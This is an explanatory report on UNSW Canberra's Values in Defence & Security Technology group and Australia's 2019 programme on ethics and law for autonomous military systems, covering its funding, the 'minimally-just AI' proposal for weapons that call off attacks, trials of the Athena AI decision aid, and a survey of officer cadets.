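# UNSW Canberra's Values in Defence & Security Technology Group and Australia's 2019 Research Programme on Ethical Autonomous Weapons

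## The 2019 programme: money, partners and aims

On 1 March 2019 the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra announced a A$9 million study of how to build ethics and law into autonomous military systems. UNSW Canberra is the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, where officer cadets take their degrees. Jai Galliott, director of UNSW Canberra's Values in Defence & Security Technology (VDST) group, and Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at Queensland, led the study, formally called the Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems. Most of the money came from the Australian Department of Defence through a research company, the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre.

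The University of Queensland's announcement, *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), used a self-driving military vehicle as its example of an autonomous system, while reporters preferred the term "killer robots". The universities also described the project as the world's biggest investment in understanding the social side of military robotics, but they gave no figures for other countries to support this claim.

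### Terms from law and design

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. There is no fixed definition, but Stanley (2025) notes in *Degrees of Defence*, a survey for the Australian campaign group SafeGround, that the International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same wording. The programme's title covered both autonomous weapons and autonomous military systems that are not weapons, such as driverless supply trucks.

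International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, puts three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are practical steps, such as verifying the target or choosing a different weapon, that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Applying these rules can be hard even for people. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle driving through a built-up area. Whoever decides on the strike has to weigh the blast's effect on nearby people and buildings, which keeps changing as the vehicle moves.

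Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, this means establishing how it will behave, since its users must be reasonably confident of that before they deploy it. Australia relies heavily on these Article 36 reviews. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) sets out the government's position that a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons is premature and that existing law is enough for now, provided states uphold it. In 2015, however, a Senate committee recommended that Australia support international efforts to regulate such weapons.

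The reviews have a practical weakness in that, as Roberson and colleagues observe, they typically happen late in the acquisition process, when there is little room left to iterate on the design.

Value sensitive design starts much earlier. Designers using this method identify the values of users and others affected by a technology, and build those values in as they design it. The reasons for using it are partly commercial. UNSW argues in *Shaping technology around the human experience* that people avoid systems that are difficult to operate, and that a useful technology can fail for lack of public support.

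### The research centre

The research centre began under the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a Defence scheme for early-stage technology that grew out of the government's 2016 defence industry policy. Part of the fund went to a new kind of cooperative research centre, in which Defence picked the field, companies led the projects and universities contributed research. The first such centre focused on trusted autonomous systems. Its founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the defence company DefendTex, RMIT University in Melbourne, and Defence's science and technology organisation.

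The centre launched formally in Brisbane on 23 May 2018. The Australian Department of Defence (2018) said its purpose was to deliver "game-changing autonomous technologies" while ensuring trusted and effective cooperation between humans and machines. Companies led its first three projects: Thales Australia led the maritime project, BAE Systems the land project and Lockheed Martin the air project. Australian Defence Magazine's list of participants at the centre's formation included UNSW in the maritime project and the University of Queensland only as a potential partner. In the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, Liivoja has since described the centre's field as ranging from self-navigating aircraft and vessels to weapons that work "without a real-time human trigger-puller". The ethics programme was therefore a small part of a centre that mainly developed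 technology for the armed forces.

The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* states that the centre was to receive A$8 million a year, up to a maximum of A$50 million over seven years. The Queensland government matched this with another A$50 million in cash and in kind. GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), an entry in the federal register of grants, lists a slightly shorter term, from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024, and a value of A$55 million, corrected from A$50 million in May 2020. The register includes the 10 per cent goods and services tax where it applies, so the correction probably reflects tax rather than new money.

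### The VDST group

Galliott had served in the Royal Australian Navy and held an Army research fellowship before leading the VDST group, according to *Jai Galliott*, a profile by the Modern War Institute at West Point. The group described itself most clearly in UNSW's *Value-Sensitive Design of Trusted Systems*, a leaflet for prospective partners. In it, the group offered to identify the ethical, legal and social values that often go unstated and to use them in developing robots, AI, cyber systems and human enhancements. Its staff were ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with active security clearances. Its partners were the Australian and US defence departments and the research centre.

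The leaflet lists two projects as "successful applications". One is an A$1 million study of the ethical and legal implications of developing trusted autonomous systems. The other is a multi-million-dollar programme "for embedding ethics and law into the design of future autonomous weapons". This is almost certainly the 2019 programme, though the public announcement referred to vehicles.

Several of the group's claims are hard to assess. It called itself Australia's first and only team devoted to inserting an organisation's values into new military and security products, and it described its method as "proven to yield better design outcomes". The leaflet cites no trial or comparison to support the second claim. It also advertises experience in "positively managing the media's coverage" of such products. Elsewhere, UNSW lists "limiting negative PR" among its goals for value sensitive design.

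These aims can conflict. The leaflet promises systems that "users, clients and the public" will accept better, but the people a weapon is used against belong to none of these groups. They influence the design only through the legal and ethical values that users hold or that the law imposes on users. The approach therefore depends a good deal on whose values the researchers collect and on how much weight the law gets when it conflicts with those values.

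### Budget and dates

The published figures for the programme differ but mostly fit together. The total was A$9 million. Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons* puts the two universities' own contribution at A$3.5 million. The remaining A$5.5 million agrees with the "more than $5 million" in SBS Persian's *Australia invests $5 million in military robots AI research*, so that figure is the government's share. On this reckoning, the programme took about a ninth of the centre's A$50 million federal grant.

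The universities announced a five-year project, but some accounts give six years. The University of Queensland's project record, *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, lists the dates as January 2019 to June 2024. That is five and a half years, which could be rounded to either figure. The centre's grant also ran out in June 2024.

Galliott also held a Defence grant that was separate from the A$9 million. GrantConnect lists it as A$610,278 to him at UNSW, from a Defence scheme for strategic policy research, for work on cultural attitudes to autonomy and on human-machine teams in the Indo-Pacific. It ran from June 2020 to May 2024, including a five-month extension. Defence's total spending on this kind of research is hard to calculate because, as Stanley points out, Australia has no central public database of defence-funded work at universities.

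### The planned work

Galliott's side of the programme started with the people who would use the machines. In the announcement, he argued that trusted cooperation between humans and machines was almost impossible without first understanding the users' ethical and legal values. The researchers therefore planned to survey Defence personnel about their expectations of autonomous systems. The VDST group's survey of officer cadets is a survey of this kind.

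The second plan was to put ethicists and lawyers alongside the programmers and engineers to find problems during design. Galliott's example, as Computerworld reported it, was a tank with a camera system that labels a figure in the landscape as a person with a weapon and aims a gun at it. Someone has to decide whether the soldier sees a percentage confidence score or a green box. The choice matters because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine suggests. Galliott argued that programmers apply their own ethics to such choices whether or not they mean to, and that the project should make this explicit and perhaps improve on it.

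The programme also planned an advisory board that organisations could consult on ethical questions. The researchers would look for ways autonomy could improve compliance with the law, for instance by teaching software to recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers to them. Liivoja went further in the announcement, arguing that autonomous systems could save lives because they might make more dependable decisions than people do in some dangerous situations.

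Athena AI, a different project of the research centre, is the best-documented attempt at pairing lawyers with engineers. It is a decision aid that recognises non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns an operator that the person or object cannot lawfully be targeted. Its designers drew on minimally-just AI, Galliott and Jason Scholz's proposal for a weapon that calls off an attack when it detects something protected. Roberson and colleagues, who include Scholz, Liivoja and an author from the company behind Athena AI, describe the work. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked through what the law of war and the rules of engagement would look like in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews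 every six months, and a risk matrix that lists a person responsible for dealing with each ethical risk.

This is good evidence that the pairing can be done and that it gives engineers something specific to build, but much weaker evidence that the product works. The article is the team's account of its own project and gives no error rates, and in 2022 the authors were still relying on further testing to provide a robust review of the design.

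### The legal work at Queensland

Liivoja worked on the legal side. He led Law and the Future of War, a research group at Queensland that studied how law constrains or enables new military technology. The Lowy Institute's staff profile *Eve Massingham* confirms that the group received Australian government funding through the research centre. Liivoja also advised government departments and travelled to Geneva twice a year for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

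The output was large, judging by the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*. Much of it concerns vehicles. Simon McKenzie, for example, asked in 2020 whether an uncrewed naval vessel counts as a ship under the law of the sea, and Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie wrote in 2022 about the legal requirement for command and what it means for autonomous platforms. The main papers on weapons are Tim McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022) and a 2022 article by Damian Copeland, Liivoja and Lauren Sanders on how far weapons reviews can address concerns about autonomous weapons.

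Legal review then became the group's most sustained line of work. The group held expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 and published a report on each, *Enhancing the legal review of autonomous weapon systems* and *Advancing the legal review of autonomous weapon systems*. Another report in 2023 examined submissions on such reviews to the United Nations group of experts, and two workshop reports in 2024 covered responsibility for autonomous systems and assurance for military AI.

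Not all of this belongs to the programme. The university does not match papers to grants, and the list includes articles on military medicine from 2018, before the programme began. People from both halves contributed to a 2021 Oxford University Press volume on lethal autonomous weapons. Galliott edited it with Duncan MacIntosh and Jens David Ohlin, and it includes a chapter by Natalia Jevglevskaja and Liivoja on humanitarian arguments for arms control.

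### After 2022

The research centre's federal grant ended on 30 June 2024. The scheme allowed a single extension of up to three years, but GrantConnect lists none. In Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems*, the centre's chief executive, Glen Schafer, looked back on six years and 23 projects and hoped that the centre could "continue to play a role". He counted a toolkit for responsible military AI and a code of practice for autonomous vessels as part of its legacy. The article does not name the ethics and law programme, but it reports that Athena AI has attracted several million dollars in investment and military orders. It is unclear whether the company has since wound up.

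The legal work continued, partly at another institution. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security took over the Queensland group's podcast in July 2024, according to the notes to Law and the Future of War's *Regulation of novel technology*. The institute also published a third report on legal review, by Copeland and Liivoja, after a meeting in Geneva in March 2025. The University of Queensland lists the report among Liivoja's works.

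It is unclear what became of the VDST group, which may have closed or simply changed its name. An undated biography, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jai Galliott*, still lists him as its director. But UNSW's own page on value sensitive design, which repeats much of the group's leaflet almost word for word, names two other researchers, Max Cappuccio and Keith Joiner, and mentions neither Galliott nor the group. Stanley's 2025 survey of defence research at UNSW Canberra also omits the group, though Stanley acknowledges that the survey is incomplete. Other people have continued research on the subject at UNSW Canberra. UNSW (2025) announced a contract, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, for a team led by Deane-Peter Baker to develop ways of measuring how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations.

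The scheme's rules required Defence to evaluate the research centre every year and required an external evaluation in the second-to-last year of funding, which would have been 2022–23. Limited searches turned up no published copy of that evaluation and no final report on the programme. The University of Queensland's *National security and defence* still features the programme but gives no findings. Defence may well hold assessments that it has never released.

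## The design argument: weapons that call off an attack

Galliott had described what an ethical weapon might look like before the programme was announced in March 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, published in the Winter 2018 issue of the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, Galliott and Jason Scholz argued that armed forces have a moral duty to fit weapons with software that cancels an attack when it detects something protected. Scholz headed the research centre that supported the programme. Because the article came out before the announcement, it shows the thinking behind the programme.

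The authors complained that fear of future AI had distracted people from improving the weapons that armies already have. Their list of incidents that AI might prevent mostly involves ordinary weapons, such as a handgun stolen from a police officer or a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. The weapon they propose can decide on its own only to call off an attack. A person still selects the target, so by the usual definition it need not be an autonomous weapon.

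### MaxAI and MinAI

Galliott and Scholz place ethical machines on a spectrum. At one end is maximally-just AI (MaxAI), a system that reasons about everything ethically permitted or required in an attack. Their example is the "ethical governor" designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. When another part of Arkin's system proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, written as constraints in formal logic, and allows the action only if it satisfies them. The check includes judging proportionality, which is far harder than recognising an object.

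Minimally-just AI (MinAI) has a much shorter list of rules, covering only what is forbidden. It looks for protected symbols and places, signs of surrender, and fighters who are out of action. Its designers fix the rules in code, which leaves the software less to interpret. It can call off an attack that a person has ordered but can never start one.

The main argument for MinAI concerns the effects of a fault. A fault in MaxAI can cause an unlawful attack because the system itself settles conflicts between values, whereas a fault in MinAI usually has the same result as not having MinAI, or cancels an attack that should have gone ahead. Cancelling an attack can also lead to deaths, for example when troops under fire are relying on it. The authors concede that MaxAI could carry out an ethically required attack even if its engineers had not foreseen the need, but they still regard MaxAI as an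 optional good and MinAI as a duty.

They also raised practical objections to MaxAI: neural networks cannot readily explain their decisions, operators who depend on them may lose their own moral skills, and a disposable weapon may not be able to carry a powerful enough computer. The last objection is now dated. Small drones can run object recognition on cheap hardware, according to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). That makes MinAI more practical too. The argument about errors depends less on the state of the technology.

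### How a MinAI weapon would work

The process has four steps:

1. People choose the target through the normal military process and give the weapon its data. They also decide what protected objects, if any, they expect to find there.
2. As the weapon approaches, its sensor checks the target area for protected symbols and signs of surrender. The weapon may also carry a list of the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.
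3. If it detects a protected object or behaviour that nobody expected, it disobeys the order and follows a failsafe instruction.
4. It logs the event, so that people can review it and hold someone accountable.

The article does not specify the failsafe. A drone could turn back, but a falling bomb has to land somewhere, and the designers would have to make sure that the alternative site was safer than the target.

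One incident on Galliott and Scholz's list is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. This matches NATO's strike at Grdelica in Serbia on 12 April 1999. The aircrew aimed at the bridge, and the train came onto it moments before the bomb hit. They then aimed a second bomb at the other end and hit the train again. At least ten people died.

With MinAI, the first bomb would have detected the train with its camera, identified it as unexpected and steered away. This would require more than the basic design, because a passenger train is a civilian object but carries no protective emblem. The software would need to recognise the train by its shape and distinguish it from one carrying troops, all in the last seconds of flight.

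If the crew had expected the train, as they arguably did when they released the second bomb, and had given the weapon that information, MinAI would have allowed the attack. The design leaves people to judge proportionality, in this case whether destroying the bridge justified the harm to the passengers.

In another variation, the enemy paints a false Red Cross on the bridge. The first weapon turns away and logs the emblem. Targeting staff can then ask the Red Cross whether it has anything there and, if not, order a new attack with the emblem marked as expected. The false emblem therefore protects the bridge only temporarily. The weakness is that staff can override the weapon in the same way if they wrongly decide that a real hospital is a fake.

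Rules about people are harder to write. Suppose designers try to spare children by having the weapon call off an attack on anyone shorter than 1.4 metres. The rule would not protect most teenagers, and if the software didn't allow for posture, it would protect a crouching soldier. Raising the threshold would spare more teenagers, but also more adult fighters. Height is also the wrong legal test, because the law protects adult civilians from direct attack as well as children. A Red Cross is a better trigger for calling off an attack because it was designed to be recognised.

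### Objections and replies

Galliott and Scholz expected critics to say that enemies would find ways around MinAI. They first reply that using a protected emblem to shield a military target is perfidy, a violation of international humanitarian law. They accept that many fighters ignore the law, so they rely mainly on the rule that only unexpected objects stop an attack. They also consider an enemy who damages the weapon's sensor, and argue that a target shooting back in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the safeguard is not needed. This reply is weak because the people shooting may be next to a clinic.

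They gave a more cautious answer to the objection that image recognition can be fooled. Researchers had shown that small changes to a road sign could make an image classifier misread it. Another team found that detectors, which must first locate the sign in a wider scene, read the same signs correctly. Galliott and Scholz took this as evidence that a universal trick would be hard to devise outside the laboratory, but called for more research. They also wanted open access to MinAI's code and data, so that people everywhere could find its faults and poorer countries could afford it.

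Recognition can fail without a clever attack. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study at UNSW Canberra in which recognition failed in some cases when weapons were painted in unusual colours. A protected emblem is simpler than a rifle, but it can be faded, dusty or partly hidden.

False alarms are a less obvious problem. Suppose 10 attacks in every 1,000 would hit an unexpected protected object, and the software catches nine of them but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 990. It would then cancel nine attacks correctly and about 50 wrongly. These figures are illustrative, but protected objects should be rare in properly planned attacks. Even a good detector could therefore produce mostly false alarms, and commanders would then be tempted to switch it off.

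People might also check targets less carefully because they trust the weapon to catch mistakes. Galliott and Scholz raise this dependence as a problem for MaxAI, but it applies to MinAI too. If the software catches 80 per cent of mistakes of a certain kind, people would have to make five times as many before the benefit disappeared. That is a comfortable margin for marked ambulances, but any extra carelessness increases the danger to civilians whom the software cannot recognise.

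Most civilians carry no symbol, so MinAI would not protect a family in an unmarked house unless its designers added some way of recognising them, which would bring back the problems of the height rule. MinAI also cannot assess whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so an attack that passes all its checks can still be unlawful.

The location list depends on somebody keeping it up to date. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the reports are right, a list of schools could have stopped the attack only if it was more current than the intelligence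 used to choose the target. A list drawn from the same old files would have repeated the mistake, which is a good reason to keep the two sources separate. Doing so would probably help more than better image recognition, since a school may look like any other building.

MinAI is therefore a sensible safeguard against a limited set of errors. The moral case for it is strong where the emblem is clear, the detector is accurate and people keep checking their targets. The article supports that case with argument and cites other people's experiments on recognition, but reports no test of a MinAI weapon.

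### The eleven principles

In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt included MinAI in a broader set of principles for military AI, which they proposed as an alternative to a ban. By then Galliott was working for Defence's science and technology organisation, and Massimiliano Cappuccio was deputy director of the VDST group. The principles draw on civilian codes and on the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Some could become engineering requirements, but most depend largely on how people and institutions behave.

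| Principle | What engineers could build or test | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Social acceptance and political legitimacy | Settings that leaders can change during a mission | Independent review and a public mandate |
| 2. National compliance | Limits for specific rules, such as those on airspace | Obedience to national law and policy |
| 3. Interoperability and mutual recognition | Communication between allies' systems | Joint training and shared commitment to the law of war |
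| 4. Justification and explainability | Records of behaviour, code and training data | A just war and good reasons for using force |
| 5. Human control and accountability | Logs of who did what | A clear chain of responsibility |
| 6. Certified safety and security | Tests against a standard | Agreement on who sets the standard |
| 7. Ethics by design | Features that earlier reviews call for | Review of dilemmas before building starts |
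| 8. No unjust bias | Tests of datasets and error rates | Judgement about which traits are relevant |
| 9. Flourishing of military personnel | Little directly | Protection from deskilling and moral injury |
| 10. Sensitivity to the environment | Recognition of cultural-heritage emblems | Decisions about acceptable damage |
| 11. Readiness for malfunction | Shutdown on a known fault, isolation of the firing unit | Help or compensation for victims |

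Principle 11 is the closest to a specification. One of its suggested measures is ending any action against a protected symbol, which is MinAI's main function. Principle 5 requires people to be accountable for a weapon's use but does not necessarily require a person to supervise an attack as it happens.

The authors say that a MinAI system meets all the minimal requirements of the principles, but their explanation covers ten of the principles and omits the eighth, on bias. This omission matters because the device relies on image recognition, and biased training data can make such software less accurate for some groups of people. The authors also say that safety certification and readiness for malfunction are achievable with recent technology, but they do not report a system that achieved either.

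They also acknowledge that the principles are necessary but not sufficient, can conflict with one another, and may be too vague to guide a decision or impossible to enforce. To address poor enforcement, they propose oversight by independent experts. They cite the collapse of Google's AI ethics board as evidence that such groups can influence large organisations, but a board that lasted barely more than a week is poor support for relying on one.

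### Athena AI and the shooting experiments

Athena AI, the research centre's decision aid, is the closest thing to a working version of the idea, although it was not part of the 2019 programme. It only warns a human operator, who can ignore it, whereas a MinAI weapon would itself cancel the attack. Roberson and colleagues describe improved ethical decision-making as a core measure of the project's success. Since they report no error rates, the best evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to this kind of warning.

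UNSW Canberra researchers first tried the product itself with officer cadets, in scenarios where people and vehicles approached a checkpoint (McLaughlin, 2023, *Gunning for an edge*). That pilot suggested that the labels had some influence on moral decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment in 2024, using mock labels that imitated Athena AI's. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object, the on-screen label was right, wrong or absent, and the cadet decided whether to shoot.

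The first 54 cadets decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The most serious errors involved an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimated how likely a cadet was to decide correctly when the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label on the screen was wrong. The chance was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if they held a camera. About two in three cadets would therefore have shot a person holding a camera, and correcting the label had an estimated effect of zero.

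The paper nevertheless describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot. It reports that they were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have fired. These figures do not fit the rest of the results. They make more sense if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the cadets fired too readily.

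The experiment gives little evidence of how people would treat an accurate system, because half of the labels the cadets saw were wrong and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The second group was also small. Still, the experiment shows that a correct warning can fail to protect anyone, which is an argument for letting the weapon cancel the attack itself.

### Measuring ethical readiness

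Deane-Peter Baker's DARPA-funded project at UNSW Canberra, which UNSW announced in 2025, was not part of the 2019 programme either. It belongs to ASIMOV, a DARPA programme that has seven contractors and develops tests rather than weapons. ASIMOV's programme manager called the effort "wildly aspirational" and did not know whether it was possible (DARPA 2024).

In a July 2025 UNSW Canberra paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass address part of this problem. They assume that ethical qualities such as proportionality can already be scored, and ask how software should weight the scores when it runs too many simulations for people to judge each one. The paper may come from the project, though it credits only the US Department of Defense.

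Their basic method weights each attribute, such as proportionality, based on how much its score varies between situations. It calculates the share *p* of the attribute's total variance that falls in each scenario, and then the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is highest when the shares are equal. The attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of the entropies for all attributes. In their invented example, a weapon's average scores for force protection and proportionality are 15 and 4 in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in another. The method gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the weapon looks better suited to the first scenario, where it scores 9.94, than to the second, where it scores 8.92.

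A second method compares the simulated variances with an expert's expectations and gives more weight to the attribute where they differ most. This changes the weights to 0.07 and 0.93 and the scores to 4.77 and 9.86, which reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement, but it also shows that the choice of formula can decide the answer. They accept that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they do not help to distinguish between the options. That might be reasonable for choosing the least bad option, but it would be dangerous in deciding whether to attack at all. Akay and colleagues leave measuring proportionality itself to future work.

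*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports another team's test of a complete simulated system, a drone that searches for military targets. DARPA funded the work, and several of the team are at Kitware, another ASIMOV contractor. They ran the drone through 215 simulated set-ups, varying such things as how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone was good at telling bystanders from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians, even in the easier set-ups. The conditions its designers set for engaging a target concerned only how confident the drone was in what it had detected, which helps explain this result. A MinAI rule would make the drone hold back when it detected a civilian, but the team did not test one. They concluded that the drone should not be used where civilians are likely to be present.

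## What officer cadets said about serving with autonomous weapons

In early 2019 the VDST group surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about going into combat alongside armed robots. The survey was the group's main attempt to learn the values of the people who would use the machines. Galliott and Austin Wyatt, a research associate in the group, published the central results in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). They believed the survey was the largest of serving military personnel on the subject.

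Of the respondents, 97.6 per cent were aged 18 to 24 and 26.8 per cent were women. Forty-five per cent were from the Army, 33 per cent from the Air Force and 22 per cent from the Navy. The article gives no response rate, so it is hard to know whether cadets who skipped the survey thought differently.

It is also unclear which grant paid for the work. The 2020 article acknowledges funding from the research centre, the Department of Defence, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Spitfire Foundation. A second article from the same data, Galliott and Wyatt's *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes...* (2021), lists only a Defence grant. Neither article's acknowledgements mention the A$9 million programme, and UNSW lists a separate A$1 million study of trusted autonomous systems that could equally have funded the survey. Galliott's Defence grant began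 in June 2020, too late to have funded the fieldwork. The research centre's support makes a link with the programme likely, but the published record does not establish one.

### The four scenarios

Galliott and Wyatt asked how willing respondents would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". All the robots were "potentially lethal", and they became more independent with each scenario. In the table, figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the article's percentages and headcounts.

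| Scenario | What the robot could do | Willing or somewhat willing | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing unless an operator controlled every function | about 94% | 3.3% |
| 2 | Some preprogrammed functions, under an operator's control | about 87% | 6.0% |
| 3 | Decide by preprogrammed rules how to use force in set areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% | about 32% |
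| 4 | Create and complete its own tasks in any environment, with no human input, and learn from its mistakes | at most about 53% | about 47% |

The big drop in willingness to serve with the robot came between the second and third scenarios, when it starts making its own decisions about force. The share of unsure respondents also rose there, from 6.8 to 16.6 per cent. But the wording changes in several ways at once, so the answers cannot show which change put people off. The third robot has no direct oversight, and the fourth also learns, sets its own tasks and can go anywhere.

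Galliott and Wyatt describe the third robot as semi-autonomous and only the fourth as a lethal autonomous weapon. The third probably also meets the usual definition, since it can use force without human oversight. The fourth resembles a science-fiction soldier more than a loitering drone. If the third counts as autonomous, a slim majority of cadets were willing to serve with an autonomous weapon, provided it followed fixed rules in a fixed area.

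### The claim of an unwilling majority

Galliott and Wyatt drew a different conclusion. They wrote that the fourth scenario was the only one in which most respondents would not deploy, and described those respondents as "a significant majority" in the paper's conclusion.

Their figures for the three services do not support that. In the fourth scenario, 41.9 per cent of Navy, 48.2 per cent of Army and 50 per cent of Air Force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Navy made up 22 per cent of the sample, Army 45 per cent and Air Force 33 per cent, which gives an overall figure of about 47.4 per cent. No weighting could produce a majority, because none of the three figures is above 50 per cent.

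One of the article's endnotes suggests how the claim may have arisen. It counts 189 of 365 Army cadets, almost 52 per cent, as expressing "discomfort" with the third robot, but that total includes the 16.4 per cent who were unsure. Only 35.4 per cent were unwilling to some degree. If the authors counted responses to the fourth scenario in the same way, their majority consisted of everyone who had not said yes. That majority would be about 64 per cent if as many people were unsure as in the third scenario. The abstracts of the three later publications from the survey neither repeat nor correct the claim.

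The Canberra Times reported that most trainee officers were "unwilling" to operate near the most autonomous robots, and that 80 per cent gave safety as their main reason. Galliott and Wyatt's article contains no such finding. They asked all respondents, including those who were willing, to rate a list of risks, and 83 per cent rated safety as important.

The differences between the services are also less reliable than they look. Galliott and Wyatt say that the Army had the highest opposition in all four scenarios, but their own figures show higher opposition in the Air Force in the fourth. The eight-point gap between the Navy and the Air Force is based on roughly 180 and 270 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Navy respondents were also more often unsure, so the fact that fewer were unwilling does not necessarily mean that more were willing.

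### What they rated as important

Respondents then rated ten possible benefits and 13 possible risks by how much each mattered to their view of deploying with such systems.

| Factor | Rated "important" |
|---|---|
| Benefit: less harm to their own forces, allies and civilians | 83–89% |
| Benefit: new jobs and skills | 33.6% |
| Benefit: lower costs | 26.5% |
| Benefit: less harm to enemy combatants | under 12% |
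| Risk: inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Risk: poor safety | 83% |
| Risk: loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Risk: unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Risk: weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Risk: damage to unit cohesion | 45.4% |

The researchers had expected cost savings to rank high, because military planners often promote them, but cadets did not rank them high. The researchers also noted the gap between cadets' ratings of loss of control and accountability, and suggested that cadets worried more about a machine going rogue than about who would be held responsible. That is plausible, although a further 29.1 per cent rated accountability "somewhat important".

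The low rating for harm to enemy combatants alarmed the researchers, who called it a warning sign and recommended more ethics training. The result is hard to interpret, because the item covered everyone on the other side. The law allows attacks on enemy fighters but protects those who have surrendered or can no longer fight, and a cadet who ticked "unimportant" may have been thinking only of the first group. A better survey would have asked separately about fighters, the wounded and prisoners. The rating still gives some reason for concern, because the ethical principle of necessity protects even combatants from needless harm, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in their paper on the shooting experiments. They also note that an official inquiry reported in 2020 on credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in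 Afghanistan.

Respondents could rate every item as important, and most rated nearly all of them at least "somewhat important". Galliott and Wyatt still describe safety, accuracy and reliability as the strongest influences on willingness to deploy. They report no test of whether the cadets who worried most about accuracy were less willing to deploy. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* makes a similar criticism of research on Australian and Korean soldiers, which it classes as more descriptive than experimental and so unable to show what causes trust.

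### The later papers

In a 2021 paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt used the survey to examine what would make a system trustworthy. Doubts about an autonomous weapon's decision-making were a bigger barrier than ease of use or how people felt about using it. The cadets wanted the decision-making to be robust, transparent and reliable, and they wanted to be able to monitor the weapon properly.

The researchers also had respondents rate five features:

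- a means of finding out who authorised the robot's actions
- a description of what it plans to do
- a way to set how much risk it takes in targeting
- confirmation that it has understood a command
- a measure of its confidence in its decisions

This is the closest the survey came to a specification. However, the cadets chose from a list the researchers wrote, which had no emergency stop and no rule like MinAI's that would make the weapon call off an attack.

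The 2021 article on themes in the debate covered who is responsible if a robot like the third one makes an error while working in its set area and in line with the manufacturer's instructions. Respondents ranked seven candidates from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". They could not answer that a candidate bore no responsibility, or that nobody could fairly be blamed, a possibility that worries many critics of these weapons.

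The most favourable account of the cadets' attitudes is a book chapter, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, in which Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka argue that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This fits the figures for the first three scenarios better than the claim that most cadets were unwilling does. They also consider whether cadets would rather oversee a robot than carry out a mission themselves, and warn that relying on such systems could erode soldiers' moral skills.

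### Civilians and other soldiers

Galliott and Wyatt set out to test the assumption that military people are more favourable to autonomous weapons than civilians are, and concluded that they had challenged it. However, the closest civilian poll suggests that civilians were less favourable than the cadets. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports a survey from November and December 2018, months before the cadets' survey. Human Rights Watch commissioned it for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Among 1,000 Australians, 59 per cent opposed using such weapons in war and 15 per cent supported it. Of the opponents, 68 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 65 per cent cited accountability and 65 per cent cited technical failure.

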